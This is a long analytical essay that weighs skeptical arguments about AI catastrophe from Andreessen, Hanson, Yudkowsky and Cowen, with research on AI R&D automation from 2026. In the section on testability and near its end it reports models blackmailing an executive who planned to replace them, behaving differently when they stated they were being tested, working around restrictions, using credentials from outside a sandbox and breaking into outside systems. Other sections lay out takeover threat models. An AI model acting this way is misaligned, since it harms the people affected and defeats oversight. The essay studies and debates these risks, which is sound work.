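The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to the June essay a week later in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He focuses on Andreessen's claim that people will control what they build, which he calls "obviously false", and says a programmer like Andreessen should know that. The people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about AI, explained to Yascha Mounk why control may be harder with AI than with ordinary software. When a traditional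 program misbehaves, programmers can usually trace the fault to particular lines and fix them. AI developers "grow" a system by training it, and can't debug it that way.

Patel's argument refutes the strong claim that people will always control what they build, but it doesn't show that losing control of AI would be fatal. The damage at Chernobyl was terrible but limited, and most engineering failures are much smaller. Someone who expects catastrophe must also argue that a failing AI system would be capable enough to resist repair. Patel thinks it might be, since AI could become more powerful than any human. Andreessen would have trouble disagreeing, because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

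He also leaves open a route to catastrophe that doesn't require AI to have goals. He agrees that AI will help terrorists and hostile governments, but replies that making a bioweapon is already a crime and that defenders will have AI too. The law does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Better defenses may well stop most attacks, but a single attack that got through would be a catastrophe if it started a severe enough pandemic.

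Patel argues that if China developed AI first, much of the harm would come from its neglect of alignment. That would make alignment a serious problem for whoever wins the race. Andreessen could answer that an authoritarian government has good reason to want obedient AI. This is plausible, but wanting obedient AI doesn't ensure that Chinese or American developers can build it.

### The charge that catastrophe is untestable

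Andreessen also considers the fear of catastrophe unscientific because, in his view, the people who hold it haven't specified what evidence would count against it. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anybody would know that a danger zone was near. He says the usual answer is that he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen.

This is a fair complaint about some versions of the worry. If a dangerous AI would behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win, good behavior is not reassuring, and it is hard to imagine a test that would be. Waiting would not settle much either. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Someone who puts it at exactly 10 percent gives humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving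 the decade, and someone who puts it at zero gives humanity a 100 percent chance. If people are still here in 2036, that will favor the second estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

But the argument for catastrophe also implies that, before any catastrophe, AI models will sometimes deceive people or break rules to finish a task, and that training will not reliably remove this habit in unfamiliar situations. If models became much more capable and never behaved this way, people who expect catastrophe should worry less.

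Researchers have looked for this behavior and found some of it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so these rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. In a further experiment, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of the runs where it stated that it was being tested.

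More recent cases happened outside staged scenarios. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

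Other results are more encouraging. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Developers can evidently reduce misbehavior they know about. But the newer model may also be better at recognizing tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

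None of these models tried to take over anything larger than an inbox or a website, and the claim that such behavior will lead to catastrophe remains a forecast. But people who worry about AI predicted behavior like this, and nobody would have predicted it from Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. His position is also hard to test. If a model blackmails someone, he can call it a bug in a computer program, and it is hard to think of any behavior he could not describe that way.

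### The lives lost to delay

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventable deaths of this kind are "a form of murder". He expects AI to find cures and prevent car crashes and pandemics, so he holds anyone who delays it responsible for the people who die in the meantime. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) grants that he would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped there, before adding a list of enemies. Delaying a good drug can kill people just as approving a bad one can, but newspapers rarely name the people who die waiting.

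Fortune asked at the time whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Many proposals cover only the most powerful general systems, and a pause on those would leave much medical AI unaffected. Andreessen's June essay suggests a different cause of delay, naming health care as one of the sectors where government intervention does the most to keep out new technology such as AI. Governments could reduce that intervention without speeding up the development of more powerful general systems.

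Some slowdowns would still cost lives, and a rough calculation shows what they would have to achieve in return. Let L be the number of lives that a one-year delay costs, N the number of people whom extinction would deprive of life, and r the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of extinction. On balance, the delay saves lives if:

r × N > L

If earlier AI medicine would save 5 million people a year, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, then delaying AI by a year for extra safety work would lose 5 million lives. With 8 billion people alive now, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would save 8 million lives in expectation, more than the 5 million lost. Cutting it only to 4.99 percent would save 800,000, and Andreessen would then be right to oppose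 the delay, even with a 5 percent risk of extinction.

| Assumption | L | N | The delay must lower the risk by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 million | 8 billion | 1 in 1,600 |
| AI would prevent nearly all deaths, including those from old age | 60 million | 8 billion | 1 in 133 |
| Only a tenth of the medical benefit needs the systems being slowed | 0.5 million | 8 billion | 1 in 16,000 |
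| 50 billion future people count too | 5 million | 58 billion | 1 in 11,600 |

The formula doesn't include the total risk. Someone who puts that risk at 20 percent should still oppose a delay that wouldn't reduce it, while someone who puts it at 1 percent might favor a delay that would halve it.

The delay could also make r negative. If careful developers paused and careless ones caught up, people would lose the medicine and face a higher risk of extinction. Andreessen's argument about China can be put in this form, although he would probably say that r is zero because AI was never going to kill anyone. A delay would also postpone any protection AI might offer against other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic.

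Counting future people makes the case for delay much stronger, and Andreessen has some reason to count them. He writes in the manifesto that the planet is "dramatically underpopulated" and that 50 billion people or more could live on it. Skeptics can reasonably object that if enough future people are counted, even a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice, and nobody can estimate whether a policy achieves that. Andreessen has also recently taken the view that change comes slowly. If hospitals take many years to adopt AI, a year's delay in building it may cause fewer deaths than he suggested in 2023.

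Calling such deaths murder adds little to the argument. Murder usually requires an intention to kill, which a cautious regulator doesn't have. If Andreessen drops that requirement, the word also applies to his own side, because a company that knowingly adds a 1 in 1,600 chance of killing everyone causes 5 million deaths in expectation.

### What past panics can show

Andreessen points out that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off moral panics. He admits that the concerns behind a panic may still be valid, and that many new technologies have caused real harm. He nevertheless treats this history as a reason to discount the current alarm about AI.

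The record of past predictions is most useful on jobs, because forecasters made similar predictions several times and economists could check them against the figures. People predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, but Andreessen notes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. AI might still be different, but people who say so have to explain why.

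Nobody can check predictions of extinction against the history of technology, because a surviving species will always find that no technology has wiped it out, whether the risks were tiny or it was lucky. The choice of examples also matters. Radio was harmless compared with leaded gasoline, and it was reasonable to fear nuclear weapons.

Suppose we ignore these problems and count 100 major technologies, none of which destroyed humanity. If each had carried an independent 3 percent chance of doing so, humanity would still have survived all 100 about 5 percent of the time. We can therefore conclude only that the average risk is unlikely to be above roughly 3 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,600, the break-even point in the medicine example, would take about 4,800 technologies without a catastrophe. We could probably reach that number by including kitchen appliances, but very little on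 the list would then resemble AI.

The record of past panics serves Andreessen better as evidence about people's judgment. If the public has repeatedly and wrongly felt sure that an invention would ruin everything, then public certainty is a poor guide to danger. This is a good reason to give little weight to frightening headlines, but it has less bearing on specific arguments about how a system might fail, particularly when they come from people who build such systems.

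When a hazard has no precedent, people have to examine how it would cause harm. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier atomic bombs to study, so they calculated how quickly the burning air would lose energy and concluded that the reaction would die out. Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI, so confident optimists and confident pessimists both have less support for their conclusions than those physicists had.

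Andreessen's history of nuclear power does support a warning that too much caution can kill people. If fear kept countries burning coal when they could have built reactors, then people died from the pollution. But a country that was too cautious about reactors can still build them later, as Andreessen wants to do, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that ended in extinction.

### Money and motives

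Faster AI development and lighter regulation would probably make Andreessen richer. Fortune noted in June 2023 that AI was central to many of the startups he invests in, and he ends the essay by saying his firm is thrilled to back as many AI engineers as it can. An interviewer quoted by Versolexis said Andreessen's firm manages over $90 billion.

This matters when readers have to take Andreessen's word for something, for example that the leading companies will compete prices down until everyone can afford AI, but it doesn't affect whether his conclusions follow from his premises. Inferring "no goals" from "not alive" is a mistake no matter who does it. Point Nine is another venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agrees with Andreessen about all the benefits but still rejects that inference, along with his attacks on other people's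 motives.

Although Andreessen writes that impugning motives is not enough, he attacks the motives of people who warn about AI. He says that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that worry about AI has become a cult. He also casts some of them as "bootleggers", who profit from the regulation that sincere reformers demand. Some researchers do earn their living by studying the danger, and would lose status or funding if it turned out to be imaginary. This is a reason to check what they report, but it does not weaken their arguments.

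By autumn 2026, critics with quite different politics were accusing AI executives of profiting from fear. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while the executives get rich. The software engineer Ian Duncan thinks a few companies are using the fear to lock everybody else out of the technology. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), he defends looking into motives under the heading "A reference check is not an ad hominem". Looking into motives seems right when outsiders can't verify a claim, such as a company's account of its own unreleased models.

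Self-interest doesn't predict everyone's position, though. Franzen reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both it and OpenAI, a former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Andreessen would explain warnings from people who stay in the industry as disguised boasting, since only an important inventor could have built something so dangerous. That may be true of some of them. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that executives who call for a slowdown may be serving themselves, but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

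## Robin Hanson's case against a sudden AI takeover

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to do most of the world's work eventually and thinks it may end up running civilization. He disagrees with Andreessen, who thinks AI will always remain a tool. But Hanson rejects the idea of a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI system or project improves itself so fast that it soon outstrips the rest of the world combined.

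Hanson argued about sudden AI takeover in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog and had long warned that a superhuman AI might kill everyone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) republished their posts with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad.

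### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. A faster chip might run better design software, which helps engineers design a faster chip. UberTool sells little and uses each round of tools to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He agreed that such loops exist and contribute to economic growth, but said they usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

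The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, and it used its own tools to improve them. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to see modern software, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

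Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse made his engineers quicker at part of their job, but they still had the same brains. An AI that gets better at designing AI improves the designer itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the growth of the reaction depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads on average to k more. If k is 0.5, a single improvement leads to two in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k stays above 1, improvement continues until the system runs short of a resource such as chips.

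Hanson's historical evidence suggests that k has nearly always been below 1 for tools inside a single firm. That evidence is weaker for a tool that can do the engineers' work, which nobody had in 2008.

### How far the winner gets ahead

Hanson also listed the factors that determine how far a market's best firm gets ahead of the others. The gap grows when past wins help a firm win again, when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and when a valuable resource is easy to seize and defend. It shrinks when firms copy each other, trade parts or share technical standards. One early form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases, and he expected leaks to keep AI developers close together too.

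Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added some, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. He also suggested that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. He argued that a world takeover would have two precedents, the first molecules that copied themselves and human brains. Chimpanzee brains have much the same design as human brains, but chimpanzees now survive only where people let them.

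The human example partly supports both of them. Humans took over as a species whose members learned from each other, and no single tribe outstripped all the others combined, which fits Hanson's point about leaks. But the division of humans into many competing groups does not help chimpanzees. If many rival AI systems displaced humanity together, it would not be a local takeoff, but it would still be a catastrophe. Hanson therefore needs another argument for a world with many powerful AIs, and the one he gives is based on law.

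He also argues that the world already contains superhuman intelligences. In an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he calls large companies and governments "superintelligent" because they manage tasks far beyond any individual. They have not exploded in capability, and they compete under law. They also build and supply most AI, and test it closely because they pay for its mistakes. (He would extend liability law to failures that mostly hurt outsiders.)

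Organizations are a useful comparison, but they have a limitation that AI might not. A firm cannot copy its best engineer a thousand times or make its whole staff think faster. Large numbers of people are also a poor substitute for ability in some tasks. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Firms improve slowly, perhaps because they consist of people.

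### A faster era for everybody

Hanson expects rapid change. He divides economic history into eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate and enormously different from the one before. The table gives his estimates in round numbers, and the last row extends the pattern.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 1,000 years | About 250 times |
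| Industry | About 15 years | About 67 times |
| Next era, if the pattern continues | About three weeks to three months | 67 to 250 times |

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which Hanson forecasts that, sometime in the next few centuries, a transition lasting roughly a decade would lead to an economy that doubles every few months or faster. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year. Hanson thinks growth within an era is steady because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the world economy.

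Two past transitions are few to extrapolate from, and estimates of the foraging economy can only be rough. Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that human brains hardly changed during any of these eras, so the trend may not continue once researchers can improve the brain itself. He also thought that people comparing such different events can too easily pick a convenient abstract pattern, a criticism that also applies to his own analogies to chimpanzees and nuclear piles.

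The disagreement is about who shares in the growth. Suppose that one project starts with a share s of the world's output and doubles its output every d months, while everyone else's output doubles every D months. The time until the project matches everyone else is:

T = log₂[(1 − s)/s] ÷ (1/d − 1/D)

If a project produced a thousandth of the world's output and doubled its own output every month, it would catch up with the rest of the world in about 10 months, assuming everyone else still doubled every 15 years. If its methods leaked and the rest of the world doubled every 1.2 months, the project would need about five years. If everyone doubled every month, it would never catch up. Hanson can therefore accept that an AI economy could grow extremely fast and still reject the claim that one project would take over.

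### "Much less than one percent"

In 2023 Hanson put the probability of a sudden AI takeover at "much less than one percent". *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* reproduces the passage, which comes from his Quillette essay. He thinks such a takeover would require too many unlikely things to happen together. Someone must find a far faster way to improve AI. The method must work across many tasks and through many orders of magnitude, and one project must keep it secret for a long time. The AI must become an agent with goals of its own, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice.

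If these six conditions were independent and each had a 30 percent chance, all six would occur about 0.07 percent of the time. But readers of the essay pointed out that the goals need not change, since an AI could have the wrong goals from the start. They also expected companies to deliberately turn AI into agents, which has since happened. Removing those two conditions raises the probability to 0.8 percent.

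The remaining conditions may also depend on one another. A method that greatly sped up AI research would probably improve many other abilities, and its owner would have a strong reason to keep it secret. If the first condition has a 30 percent chance, and each of the other three has a 70 percent chance given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of all four is about 10 percent. Nobody knows the right numbers, but a long list of requirements does not by itself make an event improbable.

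Much then depends on whether owners would notice a problem and could fix it. Hanson writes that companies and their customers roughly choose an AI's values and can test it for deception in unusual situations, as employers do with people. One reader answered that ChatGPT did seem to have roughly the values its makers chose, which supports Hanson. Others cited Nate Soares, who argues that an AI's abilities may carry over to unfamiliar domains where its alignment does not. Yudkowsky adds that people may get only one attempt at the first system that could overpower them, so tests on weaker systems may come too early to reveal the failure.

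### Law instead of shared values

Hanson thinks it is more important for powerful AI to obey a law people can live with than to care about people, which is what most alignment researchers want. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. They can live comfortably among people whose religion or taste in music they dislike.

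In the Quillette essay, Hanson imagines working adults killing all the retirees and taking their savings. He says such things rarely happen mainly because of legal punishment and social disapproval, rather than kindness. The attackers would also have to worry about a second revolution in which they might be the victims. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he therefore recommends entrenching contract law so deeply that later generations would fear that breaking it could unravel the whole system of contracts. He concedes that this would not work in every scenario.

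Hanson expects AI workers could multiply so easily that competition would push their wages close to the cost of running them. Humans who relied on wages could starve, while those who owned land, patents or computer hardware would do well. He suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. He also thinks leaving AIs free would cost little, and that enslaving any that could resent it would be dangerous.

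*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers when a powerful AI would gain by taking someone's property. Let V be the property's value to the AI, C the cost of taking it, and H what the AI would gain from whatever the human might otherwise produce with it. Theft pays if:

V − C > H

If the land under a town is worth 100 to an AI and the residents' output is worth 5, the AI benefits from respecting their property only if theft would cost it more than 95. As AI improves, the land's value to it is likely to rise and the value of the residents' output to fall. Hanson's argument must therefore depend on the cost of theft, which includes any damage to the legal system the AIs use among themselves.

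Yudkowsky replies that institutions protect those with the power to enforce them. In his view, several superhuman AIs could reach a stable agreement with each other that left humans out. American history offers some support for this, since settlers took land from Native Americans and broke treaties with them for generations while contract law among the settlers survived. Today's retirees have protections that people might lack in an AI economy. Retirees vote, and many have children who love them. Most workers also expect to be old one day, whereas AIs would not expect to become human.

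Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to develop a version of Hanson's idea. They argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. If AIs could hold property and make contracts, they would have something to lose from a conflict. Giving them these rights seems most promising while people still have something to trade or some ability to fight back, because rights under human law are worth less to AIs once they no longer need humans to enforce them.

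Hanson also discusses a slower way for people to lose control. Managers who know more than a company's distant owners can divert some of its profits to themselves, which economists call an agency rent. AI managers could do the same. Some people fear that these rents would grow with the gap in intelligence between managers and owners, but Hanson says the economic literature so far doesn't support this. That literature is based on human managers, however, who differ from their employers in intelligence by much less than a superhuman AI would.

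### AI as descendants

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that people would face much the same problem without AI. Human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of the economy. If growth speeds up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, human descendants will soon have values that people today would find alien, and they might be more powerful than older people who are still alive. In that sense, these descendants would also be "unaligned".

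Hanson concludes that much of the fear of AI is a fear of change. He thinks most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that produced the modern world, had they understood what was coming. In the Quillette essay, he accuses people of "othering" AI, treating it with suspicion because it is different. In *Regulating Infinity*, Hanson (2014) had already described the foom scenario as one in which descendants have faster growth and more changeable values, and doubted that people were worried because those descendants would be made of metal.

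One reader objected that he and his friends generally welcomed new technology but still thought superhuman AI could end the human race. Fear of change does not explain such people's worries. Another pointed out that all humans die in the foom story, which is importantly different from having grandchildren with strange opinions. Hanson suggests that older people might retire peacefully and live off their investments, but admits that such hopes are "far from assured" if a decade brings a thousand years of cultural change.

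Yudkowsky thinks machines might differ from people far more than any human descendants would. Even very odd descendants would probably still have friends and get bored, while an AI might have nothing like friendship or boredom. Hanson expects companies to design AI to think and act roughly like humans so that it can fill human jobs. He has a point, since language models learn from an immense amount of human writing. But a system can learn to write like a caring person without caring about anyone, and the resemblance may matter less as developers train models to complete tasks rather than to imitate text.

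Hanson asks why it should matter so much whether the descendants who replace people are biological. His argument does not depend on Verdon's standard of energy use.

### Waiting for the problem to appear

Hanson's advice follows from these forecasts. More than a decade after the debate, he told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people should usually wait until a problem shows itself "in a substantial form" before dealing with it. He argued that money saved now will buy more later, and that engineers who can examine a real system will waste less effort than people who imagine one. Someone designing traffic laws in 1850, for example, would have known almost nothing useful about cars. He allowed for exceptions but said somebody had to show that AI was one.

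Waiting until a problem is visible works only if people survive the first serious failure and the warning comes early enough. If a solution takes ten years to develop and the problem becomes visible five years before it is fatal, people who wait until then to start will finish five years too late. Hanson's answer depends on his forecast that progress will not be lumpy, since gradual progress gives people more time to react.

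In the same conversation, summarized by AI Impacts, he said the AI boom of the time did not look different from previous booms. He also thought there was good reason to believe that human-level AI was more than five years away.

### What AI research looks like in 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly from history because no AI could yet do much AI research. By late 2026 there was some direct evidence.

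In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the length of tasks AI can complete. A model's "time horizon" is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

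The doubling time appears fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so models could cross that range easily. Leading models are now well past it, so this does not account for their recent progress.

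Tasks that require judgment provide better evidence for Hanson. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgment is improving in some research settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched or beat the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

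AI now does a noticeable part of the work of improving AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories, and Claude then rated how automated each category was. In August Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from below 1 percent in February. Leading meant that it did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did not do any category of work with full autonomy.

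Claude did the grading, which is a weakness of the index. The share of work that Claude leads also does not measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude took over only the easiest quarter of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, the company might not speed up much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate investigation, drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

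Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce that result. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

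rate of new ideas = √(labor × computing power)

With computing power held fixed, researchers must get nine times as much done to produce ideas three times as fast. This gives a range of about 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

These figures weaken Hanson's premise that the organizations building AI improve slowly. A doubling within about a year is much more than Engelbart's team managed, and it came partly from the kind of loop that Hanson thought would run out. The doubling does not show that k is above 1, though. The same formula partly supports Hanson, because a hundredfold increase in labor produces only ten times as many ideas if computing power stays the same. To get more computing power, an AI company has to buy chips from other firms, and Hanson had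 listed dependence on suppliers among the things that keep a winner's lead small.

His claim that progress comes from many small innovations has held up better. Claude's contribution is spread across hundreds of kinds of task, and nobody has identified one discovery that explains it. There is some evidence of a larger step in 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration around then, though possibly only in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But the method spread to several companies, as Hanson would have predicted.

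The strongest evidence for Hanson is that Anthropic is not the only company trying to automate its research. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reports that its rival OpenAI is trying to do the same. Nothing in the public record looks like one project getting far ahead of all the others.

The public record is incomplete, however. Companies use stronger models internally than they sell, and according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. This secrecy is some evidence against Hanson's view that powerful techniques rarely stay secret, although keeping a secret for a few months is much easier than keeping one for years.

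A lead of a few months may also matter more if AI progress speeds up. At the current pace, a company with a three-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals' models can. If progress became ten times faster and the lead stayed at three months, its models could handle tasks more than 300 times as long. The ability to handle longer tasks is not the same as power over the world, and the lead might shrink if rivals sped up as well. Still, competition between companies in 2026 is only moderate evidence that competition will last once AI does most of the research.

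Yudkowsky's record is mixed as well. He has since written that deep learning, the method behind current AI, scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson implied. AI became useful for research well before it was superhuman, and did so inside large companies with many customers. That is closer to the world Hanson described, but it arrived far sooner than "the next few centuries" suggests.

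The evidence weakens Hanson's case for waiting more than it weakens his other arguments. Сизов also reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had broken into outside systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers now have real systems and failures to study. By Hanson's own rule, it is time to work on the problem, though the rule leaves open whether that work requires anyone to slow down.

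## Tyler Cowen, Bryan Caplan and the appeal to uncertainty, bets and market prices

Hanson's forecasts are about how AI will develop, so evidence about AI can support or weaken them. Two of his colleagues at George Mason University, Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, also doubt that AI will end the world, but their arguments require almost no knowledge of AI. Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the effects of such a large change. Caplan offers to bet against people who predict the end of the world. Three younger economists have added a test based on interest rates, which should be very high if investors expect catastrophe or explosive growth.

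### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen (2023) published *There Is No Turning Back on AI* in March 2023 on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-founded. He argues that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and no truly radical technology disrupted their lives. In his view, AI is about to bring such disruption, and people at the start of such a change have no idea where it will lead. Nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw that printing would help bring about the scientific revolution, the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, but Cowen would still choose to have the printing press.

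Cowen responds to predictions of a high risk of extinction by recommending "radical agnosticism" rather than refuting them step by step. This means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one where AI kills everyone. He also suggests that intelligent people talk themselves into more pessimism the longer they argue about the future from a blank slate. Destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything ends than to describe how a complicated society would adapt.

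Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option because the old stability is ending anyway, and people can choose only whether the upheaval comes with the benefits of AI. He adds that if America waits, it may face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He does support alignment work, and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

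Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, and argues that having no idea what it would do is not a reason to relax.

Alexander considers two better versions of the argument and objects to both. Cowen may mean that inventions have never killed everyone, so AI probably won't either. Alexander replies that one could equally cite human evolution, in which more intelligent species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. Or Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so deserves a probability of about 1 percent. By that method, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking of more reasons for its visit.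 Alexander also argues that a lack of proof doesn't make a danger's probability zero. In early 2020, the new coronavirus was spreading between people even though doctors had no evidence that it could.

### Whether uncertainty favors either side

Alexander's own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, has a similar problem. AI might kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or remain under human control, and these cannot all have a 50 percent chance. Dividing the probability evenly would give each a third, but if somebody split the last outcome into ten versions, extinction would drop to a twelfth. So ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, and Alexander says his own estimate of 33 percent for extinction comes from having thought about the question.

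Cowen is right to give little weight to any detailed story. A story with five steps, each 70 percent likely given the ones before, has only a 17 percent chance of coming true. But twenty independent routes to catastrophe with a 1 percent chance each would add up to a risk of about 18 percent. Similarly, a 100-year-old will very probably die within ten years, even though any specific cause is unlikely. We can be confident of that because we have records of many other people that age. We have no such records for advanced AI, which is a reason to be less sure of both doom and safety.

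Radical agnosticism also counts against some of Cowen's own conclusions. He expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and he thinks AI may extend American dominance. Both are long-range forecasts about a radical technology, and he says no one can make such forecasts.

Uncertainty can favor delay if a step is irreversible and waiting would reveal whether it is safe. Cowen's best argument is therefore that no one can really wait, which the starship example doesn't address. If a pause only let a less careful country take the lead, people could face the same uncertainty with worse odds. But this depends on what rivals would do and how much researchers would learn during the pause. Those are questions of fact, and the difficulty of predicting the future is no reason for someone who thinks a pause could work to change their mind.

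### The demand for a formal model

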